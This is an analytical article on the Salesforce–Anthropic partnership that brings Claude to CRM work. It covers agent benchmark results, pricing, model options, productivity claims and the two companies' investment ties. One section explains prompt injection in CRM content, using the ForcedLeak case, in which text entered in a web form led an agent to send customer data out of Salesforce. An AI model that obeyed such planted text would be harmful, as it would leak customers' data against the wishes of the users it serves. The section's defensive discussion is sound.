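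Claude passed 16 of the 18 sales tasks. This is encouraging for the plugin, but 18 tasks are too few to conclude much. Claude passed 66% of the 125 tasks in customer support, the hardest area.

These mistakes are easy to miss. In one case, a system charged a customer $15.50 twice, which left 310 loyalty points on the account instead of 155. Its reply was correct and it had taken the required actions in order, so only a check of the final record revealed the duplicate. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined more closely, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, because it would have passed tasks where the reply looked fine but something else had gone wrong.

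Another 165 tasks came with explicit prohibitions, such as a tool the system must not use or a record it must not alter. The systems respected the prohibitions 91% of the time but completed the whole task only 67% of the time. Most of the failures therefore broke no prohibition but left the task incomplete. Across the full test, the most common problem was a required action that the system didn't carry out correctly, and Salesforce's permissions can't prevent that error when Claude doesn't send a required update.

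*Claw-Eval* (2026), a broader test of AI agents, found a similar pattern. It analyzed 648 cases in which a model failed the same task on all three attempts. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 2.5% of them. Failures arose in calls that the software accepted, when the model supplied wrong values or mishandled the results, as also happened with Maria's support contract.

These figures don't measure the plugin's error rate. Banerjee and colleagues used simulated customers and Salesforce's test software, with nobody approving changes, and they didn't test Fable. Sellers who check each change should end up with fewer mistakes in their records than these figures suggest. They should also expect some inconsistency, since Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 86% over three runs of the test but passed only 78% of the tasks in all three.

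### When text misleads an agent

The errors described so far are accidental, but people can also cause Claude to make errors deliberately. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. If a stranger's email contains a sentence that reads like a command, an agent may obey it, a problem known as prompt injection. CRM systems are particularly exposed because customers and strangers write much of their content, including emails, support requests and web form enquiries.

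Salesforce has already dealt with a case of this. In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak. Text an outsider entered in a web enquiry form could lead an agent to send customer data out of Salesforce. Salesforce responded by restricting its agents to a list of trusted web addresses. This is more reliable than instructing the model to be careful, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a trick. But the restriction protects Agentforce, and the plugin runs in Anthropic's software.

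Inherited permissions limit the damage a misled agent can do, but they don't prevent it. Salesforce can check that Maria is allowed to open a record, but not whether Claude requested it because she asked or because of something in an email. A misled agent could therefore reach everything she can. Requiring her approval for changes would give her a chance to stop an unwanted one, if she noticed it, but Claude can often read records without asking her.

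Anthropic says it trains Claude to resist such attacks and screens for them, but that the remaining risk is "non-zero". It advises Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, keep Claude away from files with sensitive information and limit its web access to trusted sources. Keeping Claude away from sensitive information is hard with a plugin whose purpose is to read customer records. Limiting web access is more practical, since an administrator can switch off web search and Claude's access to the Chrome browser, but sellers would then lose part of the account research that Anthropic lists among the plugin's main uses.

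## Claude inside Salesforce's own products and Slack

A company can use Claude without opening Anthropic's software. Suppose Maria's employer puts an Agentforce agent on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The employer buys the finished agent from Salesforce, and Salesforce buys access to the language model behind it. With the plugin, by contrast, the employer has its own Claude subscription, and Salesforce supplies the records, permissions and rules.

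The plugin works only in Claude, so anyone who uses it has already chosen Claude. Salesforce picks the default model in its own products, and customers can change it in many of them.

Benioff doubts that many customers care which model Salesforce uses. On the company's August earnings call, he predicted that businesses will "consume AI through packaged software", and compared the model to the chip in a data centre, which most people couldn't name (Salesforce, 2026). He had just spent two months visiting customers in Europe, and said none had really asked him whether Salesforce would use open-source or frontier models. He has an interest in this view, since he sells packaged software. It also fits poorly with a partnership named after a model. If he is right, Salesforce could replace Claude without many customers minding.

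### Default, option or launch partner

Claude's position varies from product to product:

| Product | What it does | Claude's position | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Reasoning Engine | Plans what an Agentforce agent does next | One option | Models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, or the customer's own |
| Agent Builder | Lets customers assemble their own agents | One option | The same list |
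| Agentforce Vibes | Writes software for the Salesforce platform | Default | Depend on which AI provider the company has set up |
| Agentforce Coworker | Assists employees inside Salesforce's own screens | Default | None named in the August release |
| Slackbot | Acts as a personal assistant in Slack | Default | None named in the August release |
| Claude Tag | Joins team conversations in Slack | Anthropic's own product | Other companies' agents |
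| Slack Code | Gives people and coding agents a shared channel | Launch partner | Devin, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Vercel's agent |

### Choosing a model for an Agentforce agent

Agentforce customers who keep the default setting may not be using Claude. According to Salesforce's developer guide *Supported Models*, the default is a mix of models that Salesforce manages, "currently including GPT-4o", an OpenAI model from 2024. Customers who want Claude can switch to a second setting, which runs it on Amazon's cloud.

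The guide is undated, and parts of it are obsolete. It lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the Amazon-hosted model, but further down, Salesforce includes Sonnet 4 among the models whose requests it redirects to newer ones. The standard mix may also have changed. Still, the guide is consistent with the wording of the August release, which describes Claude only as "a" reasoning model for Atlas.

Salesforce lists eight Claude models, more than a dozen from OpenAI, several from Google, two from Amazon, and two from Nvidia that are still in beta. The newest Claude models on the list are Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The list doesn't include Opus 5, which came second in Salesforce's own test of CRM agents in October, or any of the Fable family. Customers can also connect a model through their own account with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI or Google, or use an open connector for almost any other model.

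Only Anthropic's and Amazon's models run entirely inside Salesforce's trust boundary, which could lead a bank to choose one of them. Claude can also read very long documents, but customers may lose that benefit if they turn on data masking, which hides personal details from the model. With masking on, Salesforce limits every model to 65,536 tokens at a time, or roughly 50,000 words.

A single agent can also use several models. Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* gives the example of an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, except for the part that handles reservations, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. EinsteinHyperClassifier, a small Salesforce model, often decides which part should handle a request. If the grocery chain's buyer asked such an agent to move an installation date, Salesforce's model might route the request and Gemini might answer it. Claude would not be used,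 even though the agent nominally runs on it.

Replacing a model is technically easy, but Salesforce warns that some supported models may not suit a particular agent, and tells customers to test thoroughly before putting one into use. The need for testing is probably a bigger reason than loyalty that companies stay with the model they started with.

### Vibes and Coworker

Agentforce Vibes is for programmers who adapt Salesforce to a company's needs. Salesforce says Vibes can analyse existing code, make changes across a project, update documentation and split larger jobs among several subagents. It also suggests code as the programmer types.

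Claude is the default here, but the programmer can switch models mid-conversation, according to Salesforce's *Model Selection*. The available models depend on the company's AI provider and licence. Among the Claude models, Salesforce suggests Opus for planning and difficult bugs, Sonnet for everyday work and Haiku for quick questions. Opus is slower and uses more tokens.

Salesforce has explained less about Coworker. On the August call, Benioff said it is inside Lightning, Salesforce's standard interface, and uses the same AIforce layer as the plugin. Coworker therefore seems to offer people working in Salesforce much of what the plugin offers people working in Claude. Benioff called it "our fastest growing AI product" but didn't say how many people use it.

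### Slackbot, Claude Tag and Slack Code

Salesforce released a rebuilt Slackbot in January 2026. It can draft documents, schedule meetings, find information in old conversations and fetch data from connected systems, according to *Salesforce Launches Slackbot as Personal AI Agent to Eliminate Context-Switching* (Law, 2026). It was initially available only on two of Slack's paid plans, Business+ and Enterprise+. Benioff told investors that it had a million active users by August.

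Slackbot, a Salesforce product that runs on Claude, works for one person at a time. Maria might ask it privately what her colleagues have written about the grocery chain. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that runs in Slack, works for a group. If Maria brings it into her team's thread, everyone sees the question and the answer, and Claude Tag keeps the context of that channel for next time.

Slack Code is less tied to Claude than the Claudeforce release might suggest. Salesforce (2026) announced it for all Slack plans on 25 August, the day before Claudeforce. When someone tags a coding agent in a conversation, the agent opens a new channel for the job, with tabs for the discussion, the plan, the exact code changes and a preview of the result. According to Techzine, colleagues who can't program can also follow the work and pause or stop the agent. When the work is finished, the channel archives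 itself and leaves a record.

Anthropic is one of several founding partners of Slack Code. Techzine counts four: Anthropic, Cognition (which makes Devin), GitHub and Vercel. Slack's launch post also names OpenAI. Customers must arrange access to the coding agents separately, so the commercial arrangement resembles the plugin's, with customers bringing Claude and Salesforce providing the place where it works.

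The description of Claude as "the default model for Slack" must therefore refer to Slack's own AI features, chiefly Slackbot. Salesforce also promotes agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Notion and others in Slack, and a team that prefers ChatGPT can use it in the same channels.

### How Salesforce uses Claude

Salesforce's engineers were using Claude Code heavily before the August deal. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that they used it to finish a 231-day migration in 13 days, and that Benioff credited a 30% rise in productivity. (A migration moves software or data from one system to another.)

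The migration went almost 18 times faster, but the 231 days are presumably an estimate, since nobody is likely to have done the same job twice. Migrations also suit AI unusually well because they involve many repetitive changes and engineers can check the new system against the old one. The 30% is a better guide to engineering as a whole, if it is right. People Matters' *Salesforce claims Slack AI tools saved employees 3.8 million work hours annually*, on the results for the quarter to April, puts the gain at about 3%. It also reports that Salesforce had doubled the number of software features it shipped in a year while keeping its engineering staff at about 15,000, which would be a 100% increase per engineer. Either the 30%, 3% and 100% figures measure different things or at least one is wrong.

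Salesforce executives were using Claude for sales before the plugin existed. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president and chief operating officer, told investors that he and his team had built Claude agents that inspect the pipeline and warn of risks to the month's or quarter's sales.

Before he visits a country, Milano has Claude look up every open deal there and write to the seller responsible, offering help and copying in the seller's managers. He tells it to "make it sound like it's me", and checks the messages before about 50 of them go out. He said on a public earnings call that everyone then works through the weekend and deals close faster, and he asked listeners not to mention this to his team. Claude makes it possible to send 50 personal messages, but it's hard to know how much of the effect comes from Claude, because sellers might work just as hard after any personal message from the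 company's president.

Benioff also said that the heads of Salesforce's operating units had run their businesses with Claudeforce that quarter, and that this was one reason for the quarter's strong results. He did not compare those results with those of units or quarters that didn't use it.

### How Anthropic uses Salesforce and Slack

Anthropic's sales team keeps its records in Salesforce and reads them through Claude. In a CNBC clip that Salesforce played on the call, Amodei described a demonstration in which his chief commercial officer asked Claude for the biggest accounts Anthropic was trying to win and the risks of each. Amodei said that Claude had long sped up Anthropic's research, but that this was the first time it had greatly sped up sales.

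Salesforce says Anthropic also buys some of its more routine products, including Shield for security, Backup for recovering lost data, and Sandboxes, which are copies of a system for testing changes. An AI company could in principle write its own customer database, so these purchases are modest evidence that Anthropic doesn't think building one is worth the trouble. They are weaker evidence of what other firms would choose, because Anthropic has commercial reasons to be a good customer of Salesforce.

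In Slack, Anthropic's staff use Claude to summarise threads and guide the sales team. Anthropic also uses Slackbot, which runs on Claude. UC Today's *Benioff Says Slack Was Always Built for the Agentic Era* lists Anthropic among the customers whose employees report saving 90 minutes a day.

### Does Slackbot save 8.1 million hours?

Salesforce reports that its own use of Claude through Slackbot produces "8.1M hours of annualized productivity gains" for its employees, up from 3.8 million the previous quarter.

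The figure of 8.1 million hours is less dramatic when divided across the whole workforce. Slack's *How Salesforce Built the AI Agent 85,000+ Employees Can’t Live Without* implies a saving of about 95 hours per employee per year, or 1.8 hours a week. People Matters puts the workforce at more than 80,000, which would make it 1.9 hours a week. Around 22 minutes per working day is a believable saving for someone who has Slackbot find a few documents and summarise a long thread.

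The 8.1 million hours figure is "annualized", which means that Salesforce projected its recent pace over a year and had not yet saved that many hours. If it multiplied one quarter by four, Slackbot saved about two million hours from May to July and a little under one million in the previous three months.

The average is also far below Salesforce's other claims. Slack says in the same article that Slackbot saves its 85,000 employees "up to 20 hours per week", though Salesforce explains elsewhere that this applies only to Slackbot's "most dedicated users". If every employee saved 20 hours a week, the total would be 88 million hours a year, almost eleven times the official figure. Even 90 minutes a day for everyone would come to 33 million hours a year.

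Employees who don't use Slackbot account for part of the gap. According to 4o4-ai's machine-written summary of a VentureBeat report, two-thirds of Salesforce's staff tried it and 80% of those kept using it regularly. That would be about 45,000 people, each saving 3.4 hours a week. The share of staff who use it has probably risen since then, which would lower the average time saved per user.

Salesforce did not explain in the release or on the call how it counted the hours. It may have asked employees, since they describe savings of two to 20 hours a week in the same summary. People are not very good at estimating how long a task would otherwise have taken, and employees may overstate the savings from a product their company sells. Salesforce may instead have counted the tasks Slackbot did and assumed a time saving for each. At ten minutes per task, for example, 11 tasks per employee per week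 would be enough to reach 8.1 million hours. With this method, doubling use would double the total, regardless of the quality of the answers.

Salesforce's dollar estimates make the figure of 8.1 million hours harder to interpret. Salesforce has put Slackbot's internal productivity gains at about $6 million, and The Letter Two's *Slackbot Steps Into the AI Spotlight* (2026) reported $6.4 million in April. Dividing $6.4 million by even the earlier figure of 3.8 million hours gives only $1.68 per hour of employee time. At a hypothetical cost of $60 an hour, 8.1 million hours would be worth $486 million. The two estimates can't be measuring the same thing, perhaps because the dollar figure covers a shorter period or only some kinds of work.

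If Salesforce counted the same way in both quarters, the rise from 3.8 to 8.1 million is decent evidence that its employees use Slackbot much more than they did, but poor evidence that they get more done. An employee who saves ten minutes on a summary may spend five checking it, or may have asked for a summary of something they would otherwise have skipped. The figure also doesn't show that Claude does the job better than another model would. Salesforce could have learned more by giving Slackbot to some teams a few months before others and comparing their work, but according to VentureBeat, it tested Slackbot across the whole company before it went on sale.

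## What customers pay, and what the two companies buy and own of each other

A customer that wants Salesforce in Claude signs a separate contract with each company. Salesforce charges for each seller's licence and for some of what Claude does in Salesforce's system, and Anthropic charges for Claude. "You can't buy this on one piece of paper at the moment," Stokes told Nuñez.

Seat licences are a fixed cost, so Maria's employer knows in January roughly what it will spend on them that year. The cost of Claude depends partly on how much she uses it. Forrester describes Claude Cowork licences as "priced by consumption band", which presumably means that a company pays more once its use passes certain levels.

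### Which Salesforce edition a customer needs

Salesforce sells its software in editions, and the more expensive ones include more features and higher limits. On its new price list, Core costs $195 per user per month, Advanced costs $395 and Max costs $550. Customers on older editions keep their existing prices.

On the August earnings call, Milano told investors that customers would have to upgrade to "our premium editions" to buy Claudeforce, and Benioff said the same of Headless 360. This is stricter than the requirement for the hosted MCP servers, which is Enterprise Edition or above. Redress Compliance's *Salesforce Headless 360 and the January 2027 Renewal Window* (2026), a research note from a software-licensing consultancy, gives the same requirement for those servers. Perhaps Salesforce reserves the ready-made plugin for premium customers and lets the others connect Claude themselves.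 Benioff's remark about Headless 360 doesn't fit that explanation well, so a customer should get the requirement in writing.

Neither executive said which editions count as premium. On the same call, Robin Washington, Salesforce's finance chief, described two bundles as premium, Agentforce 1 Edition and Agentforce for Apps. Max appears to replace Agentforce 1 Edition at the same $550 price. Agentforce for Apps may be the employee add-on that Redress Compliance lists at about $125 per user per month, which would bring a Core licence to $320.

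Milano said customers pay Salesforce 60% to 80% more when they move to the higher editions. Going from Core to Max raises the list price by 182%, so he can't have meant that move at list price. Adding $125 to Core raises its price by 64%, which is within his range. Discounts could also explain the difference, since large customers rarely pay list price.

Milano added that only 5% of the office workers who use Salesforce's sales and service products had upgraded so far. If that figure is right, about 95% of them would need a more expensive licence before they could use the plugin. Sasha Semjonova, who writes for the trade site Salesforce Ben, asked whether the licence requirement would shut out much of the customer base.

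### What Salesforce charges for Claude's calls

Each edition includes an allowance of API calls, which Stokes said is larger in higher editions. According to Redress Compliance, ordinary operations on records count against this daily allowance, so moving the closing date of Maria's grocery deal costs her employer nothing extra if the company stays within its limit.

Other operations cost money from the first call. When Claude triggers an action by an Agentforce agent, Salesforce deducts 20 Flex Credits, its prepaid units of use. Salesforce sells these at $500 per 100,000, so each action costs ten cents.

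Salesforce has also created two categories of use that it has not yet priced, operations on records and the automated workflows that an agent triggers. Redress Compliance expects Salesforce to price at least the first, and says the two make up most of the use that agents generate. Washington confirmed in August that the company was still "working through Headless monetization". A customer that builds its sales routine around Claude now does not yet know what the most common operations will cost.

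Redress Compliance advises customers to make sure, before they sign, that the contract includes a cap and fixes the rate for every year of the subscription. This is sensible for any company planning heavy use, but it may be hard for a small company, which has little to bargain with.

### A team of 100 sellers

The plugin's cost for a team can be estimated, with one gap. A public price for the Claude Enterprise seats the sellers would need is hard to find, so the example leaves it as S, the monthly price of one seat. It rests on these assumptions:

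- The company pays list prices, has 100 sellers on Core, and moves them all to Max.
- Each seller makes 20 requests a day on 220 working days, or 440,000 requests a year for the team.
- For an average request, Claude reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000. The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026) gives the price of Claude Opus 4.7 in May as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so each request costs 30 cents.
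- Anthropic bills all of this use at those rates, on top of the seat price.
- Each seller triggers five Agentforce actions a day, or 110,000 a year for the team. Salesforce includes a million Flex Credits a year with Agentforce 1 Edition, and the example assumes the same for Max. They cover the first 50,000 actions.
- Ordinary record operations stay within the daily allowance.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
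|---|---|---|
| Max licences | 100 × $550 × 12 | $660,000 |
| Claude use | 440,000 × $0.30 | $132,000 |
| Agentforce actions | 60,000 × $0.10 | $6,000 |
| Ordinary record operations | Within the allowance | $0 |
| Claude seats | 100 × S × 12 | 1,200 × S |

The total is $798,000 plus 1,200 × S. A seat price of $20 would add $24,000, and one of $100 would add $120,000. For a different team, the formula is:

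Annual cost = 12 × N × (E + S) + R × T + A × $0.10

N is the number of sellers, E the monthly price of the Salesforce edition, R the number of requests a year, T the token cost of an average request, and A the number of Agentforce actions beyond the allowance. If the Claude contract includes some use in the seat price, R should count only the requests beyond the included amount.

The team was already paying $234,000 for Core, so the plugin adds $564,000, not counting the Claude seats. The change of edition accounts for $426,000 of that, about three-quarters, and is the assumption that affects the total most. The company saves $186,000 if Advanced is enough, or $276,000 if Core with the $125 add-on is enough.

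Doubling the tokens per request would add $132,000. Claude usage would have to be more than four times the assumed level to add as much as the upgrade does. That could happen, because a review of 40 deals with all their emails might take several hundred thousand tokens, and an agent that works in steps may read the same material more than once. A cheaper model would reduce the cost.

A future charge for ordinary record operations would matter less unless Salesforce set it high. If each request needs three calls, the team makes 1.32 million calls a year. A hypothetical price of one cent per call would add $13,200 a year, and ten cents, the price of an Agentforce action, would add $132,000.

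An extra $564,000 a year comes to $5,640 per seller. If a seller's time costs a hypothetical $60 an hour, each would have to save 94 hours a year, or about 26 minutes per working day, to cover it. With the $125 add-on instead of Max, that falls to about 13 minutes. Many sellers could plausibly save that much, though they would have to subtract the time they spend checking Claude's work. A company already on Max has a much easier decision, since it would pay only for Claude and the metered actions.

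### Revenue for the sellers, "mystery costs" for the buyer

Mike Spencer ran investor relations at Salesforce until August 2026, when he took on a broader role in its finance department. In an interview reported by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he said that when customers access Salesforce data from Claude, both companies charge for the usage. He also expected the integration to lead Salesforce customers to move to higher subscription tiers.

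At least for now, Salesforce earns far more from the upgrades than from metered actions. In the example, it earns an extra $426,000 from the new licences and $6,000 from metered actions. Anthropic gets the $132,000 for use, plus whatever it charges for the seats.

Most of Salesforce's overall revenue also still comes from subscriptions. The company is expanding consumption pricing, but S&P Global (2026) reports that more than 95% of its revenue remains "ratable", meaning that Salesforce books it evenly over the life of a contract. Benioff told investors that the company was "still trapped in some ways in old per user pricing models". For now, though, Salesforce makes money from Claudeforce through per-user pricing.

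Forrester asks buyers whether they are ready for "a surge in mystery costs from Anthropic and from Salesforce". Its analysts say costs could rise if a company builds its own workflows on top of Salesforce's skills, which would use more of Claude, or if it encourages salespeople to experiment, which would produce more calls to Salesforce's servers. They recommend starting small and watching a cost dashboard from the beginning.

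Spencer's and Forrester's points are compatible, because customers will struggle to predict the same usage that brings in money for the two companies. Nobody approves each of Maria's questions the way a manager usually has to approve a new seat licence. The cost also depends on how Salesforce and Anthropic wrote the 37 skills, because a skill that has Claude read every email on a deal uses more tokens than one that has it read the latest three. A pilot with ten sellers for a month or two would give a company its own figures for R and T, the two numbers in the formula that it can't get from a price list.

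### The $300 million forecast

Salesforce is also a large buyer of Claude. In an episode of the *All-In* podcast published on 15 May, Benioff said, "I am going to probably use $300 million of Anthropic this year", according to Quartz (2026). Some accounts describe this forecast as a commitment to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens in 2026, but the August release contains no spending commitment.

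Benioff also said on the podcast that he wanted an "intermediary layer" to send difficult tasks to a model such as Claude and simple ones to smaller, cheaper models. If Salesforce builds or buys one, its bill from Anthropic could be lower than the forecast.

The Next Web reported that almost all of the money would go on coding. $300 million divided among Salesforce's roughly 15,000 engineers is $20,000 each per year, or about $1,670 a month, which is three times the list price of a Max licence. This gives some idea of what heavy use of an AI agent costs. A salesperson's use could become expensive too if it came to resemble a programmer's.

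Salesforce may pay more for Claude in total than Benioff forecast. He was talking about his own company's coding, so the figure probably leaves out the tokens that Slackbot and Agentforce use to serve customers. He also made the forecast three months before Salesforce promised Claude Enterprise to its office staff.

The $300 million is small relative to either company's revenue. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives Salesforce's revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 as $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion, so the token bill would be about 0.65% of revenue. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of Salesforce's forecast spending is $75 million, or 0.44% of that.

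Anthropic's payments to Salesforce are undisclosed, but they are almost certainly smaller than Salesforce's payments to Anthropic. Even 10,000 Max licences at list price would cost $66 million a year, or 0.14% of Salesforce's revenue. Benioff told investors that nine of the top ten AI companies, including Anthropic, had increased their combined spending with Salesforce by 435% in a year. He didn't give the starting amount, so their current spending can't be calculated from that percentage.

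### Salesforce's shares in Anthropic

Salesforce's first investment in Anthropic, in early 2023, was part of the funding round known as Series C. By its venture capital arm's own account, it joined every later round through at least Series G in February 2026, according to Navirum, a consultancy that installs Salesforce software. Quartz reported in May that Salesforce had invested more than $300 million in total and owned about 1% of Anthropic. (The similarity to the token forecast is a coincidence. One figure is for shares bought over three years, and the other is for a year's use of Claude.)

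In its next round, on 28 May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. *Salesforce scoffs at SaaSpocalypse fears with a crushing earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) calls Salesforce one of the main investors in that round. Salesforce's accounts make this doubtful and suggest that its stake in Anthropic is closer to 0.5%.

At the end of January 2026, Salesforce (2026) valued its portfolio of strategic investments at $7.59 billion. Anthropic made up about 22% of it, according to the later quarterly filing that OpenCapital reproduces, so the stake was worth about $1.7 billion. By the end of July, Anthropic's share of the portfolio had grown to about 45%.

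Salesforce carries a private company's shares at what it paid for them, and changes the value when someone buys similar shares at a different price. The May round set such a price. Wheatley puts the resulting gain at more than $2.6 billion. The portfolio stood at $7.77 billion at the end of April, so if nothing else in it changed, the total rose to about $10.4 billion. Of that, 45% is $4.7 billion, close to the $5 billion that Stan reported in August.

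At a valuation of $965 billion, a stake of $4.7 billion to $5 billion is about 0.5% of Anthropic. A 1% stake would have been worth $9.65 billion, nearly as much as the entire portfolio. The 1% figure may have been rounded up, or may date from before Anthropic issued new shares to other investors, which would have reduced Salesforce's percentage.

The same numbers limit what Salesforce could have paid in May. Its stake began the year at $1.7 billion and gained $2.6 billion, so it would be worth $4.3 billion without new purchases. This leaves at most about $700 million for all the shares Salesforce bought in 2026, or roughly 1% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in the May round. Salesforce may well have taken part, but it was not one of the main investors.

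### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. It had priced them at $83 the day before (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic said it covered 1.127 billion shares, or $93.5 billion at that price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) calls it the biggest initial public offering ever.

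Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The price soon fell, and the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that the $83 share price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, and allowing for the new shares, Salesforce's stake was worth around $7 billion if it had kept all its shares. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering, but Anthropic did not name them when it announced the price.

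The listing changes how Salesforce accounts for the stake. While Anthropic was private, Salesforce changed the stake's value in its books only after a new funding round or comparable sale. Salesforce values publicly traded shares at the market price and counts the gains and losses in its reported profit. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would give Salesforce a paper loss of about $700 million, more than twice what Benioff expected to spend on tokens in a year.

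### Circular deals

Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, buys from it and sells to it. Investors have worried about such arrangements among AI companies because the money a company invests can come back to it as revenue. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in a young AI company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $100 million in revenue and owns some shares, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the investment stops, the revenue stops too, and the shares probably lose value at the same time.

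Anthropic's much larger relationships with Broadcom, Google and Amazon look more like this. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. Google invested about $10 billion when Anthropic went public, and the further financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values Amazon's and Google's combined stakes at more than $300 billion. Both companies rent computing power to Anthropic and resell its models.

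The sums passing between Salesforce and Anthropic are too small for circular financing to be important. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it, so it does not need Salesforce's investment to pay for its CRM licences. It would presumably need a customer database whoever owned its shares. Salesforce's engineers also have a use for Claude Code regardless of the stake.

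Salesforce would lose money if it bought Claude only to raise the value of its own shares in Anthropic, so it must want the tokens for some other reason. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annual revenue, estimated as four times its third-quarter revenue. If investors valued every extra dollar of revenue at that rate, Salesforce's $300 million in spending would add $6.6 billion to Anthropic's value, and Salesforce's 0.5% stake would gain $33 million on paper.

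The circularity matters more when judging each company's praise of the other. Benioff cited AI companies' spending with Salesforce as evidence that AI would not replace CRM software, and gave Anthropic as his example. Amodei told CNBC how much the joint product had helped his sales team, in the same week that Salesforce wanted to impress investors. Both men may believe what they said, but each had a commercial reason to say it. A customer with no stake in either company, such as a bank or insurer, would provide better evidence if it paid for the plugin, renewed after a year and published its costs.

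## The fear that AI will replace business software, and Benioff's answer

When Benioff cited AI companies' spending on Salesforce, he had been arguing with investors for about a year. In September 2025, he called it "nonsense" that AI would end SaaS, according to CRN's *Salesforce Q2 Earnings*. In December, CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* quoted him complaining of "a false narrative that somehow the core is in jeopardy" because of large language models. By the core he meant Salesforce's established products, such as its sales software. In February 2026, software shares fell so sharply that people gave the fear a name.

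### The sell-off of early 2026

The name came from the investment bank Jefferies. "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse,'" said Jeffrey Favuzza of its equity trading desk in Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’*, published in early February.

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, which was less than three weeks old. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach) describes them as sets of open-source files for a test version of Cowork that ran only on Macs. They covered legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. The legal tool got most of the attention. On Tuesday 3 February, investors sold shares in suppliers of legal and other data, such as Thomson Reuters and Experian, and then in software companies generally (Axios, *The AI disruption in software is here*, 2026). Fortune (2026) puts the day's losses at $300 billion.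 Salesforce's shares fell nearly 7%. By the end of Thursday, the software companies in the S&P 500 had lost about $1 trillion in market value since 28 January, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters.

Salesforce announced its own Cowork plugin, Salesforce in Claude, about seven months after other Cowork plugins helped drag down its shares.

Anthropic contributed to the fall, but headlines such as Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026) overstate its part. The trillion dollars includes losses from the two days before the plugins came out. On 29 January, Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value after reporting slower growth in its cloud business, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The S&P's software index dropped 8.7% that day, as *Software Stocks Hit by Fears of AI Preemption* reports. That was roughly as much as it lost over 3, 4 and 5 February,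 when it fell by nearly 4%, 0.7% and 4.6%, or about 9% altogether.

The earlier losses were also related to AI. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, said after the 29 January results that the market was already pricing in a "worst-case scenario that software is dead". Cowork itself had come out earlier in January. IGV, a widely followed fund of software shares, lost 15% that month, its worst month since 2008. The plugins seem to have given investors a concrete reason to sell when software shares were already falling.

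Published totals for the damage range from $285 billion to $2 trillion because they cover different companies and periods. The Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors, counts only legal publishers and related technology firms over five trading days. Dubach appears to measure the $2 trillion from the software fund's peak in September 2025.

Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, found that shares in software companies whose revenue was growing by more than 20% a year had risen in 2026, while shares in slower-growing ones had fallen. Salesforce's revenue was growing by less than 10%. He compares the 2026 fall with February 2016, when weak forecasts caused LinkedIn's shares to fall 43% and Salesforce's 13% in one day. That sell-off reversed within weeks, but Tunguz points out that nobody in 2016 doubted that companies would keep buying CRM software.

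### What Benioff said on 26 August

Benioff opened his part of the August earnings call with the SaaSpocalypse and said it was time for "this nonsense" to stop. According to Salesforce's transcript, he went through the sceptics' predictions one at a time:

| Prediction | Benioff's answer |
|---|---|
| Customers will need fewer seats | Seats for sales, service and Slack all grew over the past year |
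| Customers will leave | Attrition, the rate at which Salesforce loses existing business, was near its lowest ever |
| Customers will pay less and sign shorter contracts | Bookings of the two premium bundles more than doubled in a quarter, and contracts got longer |
| Agents will kill apps | Agents' use of Salesforce through MCP servers and the command line rose sixfold |
| AI models will remove the need for CRM | Nine of the ten leading AI companies are customers, and their combined spending rose 435% in a year |

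Benioff also argued that companies need both language models and software like his, because models are probabilistic and their answers can vary, while Salesforce's database and rules always give the same result. According to TechRadar, he told CNBC that AI models require the "intelligence, security and controls" that Salesforce provides.

Three weeks later, at Dreamforce, Benioff called this fear "crazy nonsense" (Moore, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the SaaSpocalypse is 'crazy nonsense'*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, agreed on stage and said that AI would make software much better. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so it benefits when AI companies and software companies use more AI.

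Benioff mostly answered investors' worries about the future by talking about the present. John DiFucci, an analyst at Guggenheim Securities, made this point to him on the call, saying that investors weren't looking at what Salesforce might gain from AI, because they "were just afraid things were going to deteriorate into something". He added that the word SaaSpocalypse would become history if attrition stayed low and new business stayed strong.

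The sceptics also have at least three separate arguments, and an answer to one may be no answer to the others.

### Fewer employees, fewer seats

One argument starts from the way Salesforce charges:

1. Agents take over part of the work that employees do in Salesforce.
2. Employers get the same work done with fewer people.
3. They renew fewer licences, because Salesforce charges for each person.
4. Salesforce's revenue falls, unless it charges more for the remaining seats or for what the agents do.

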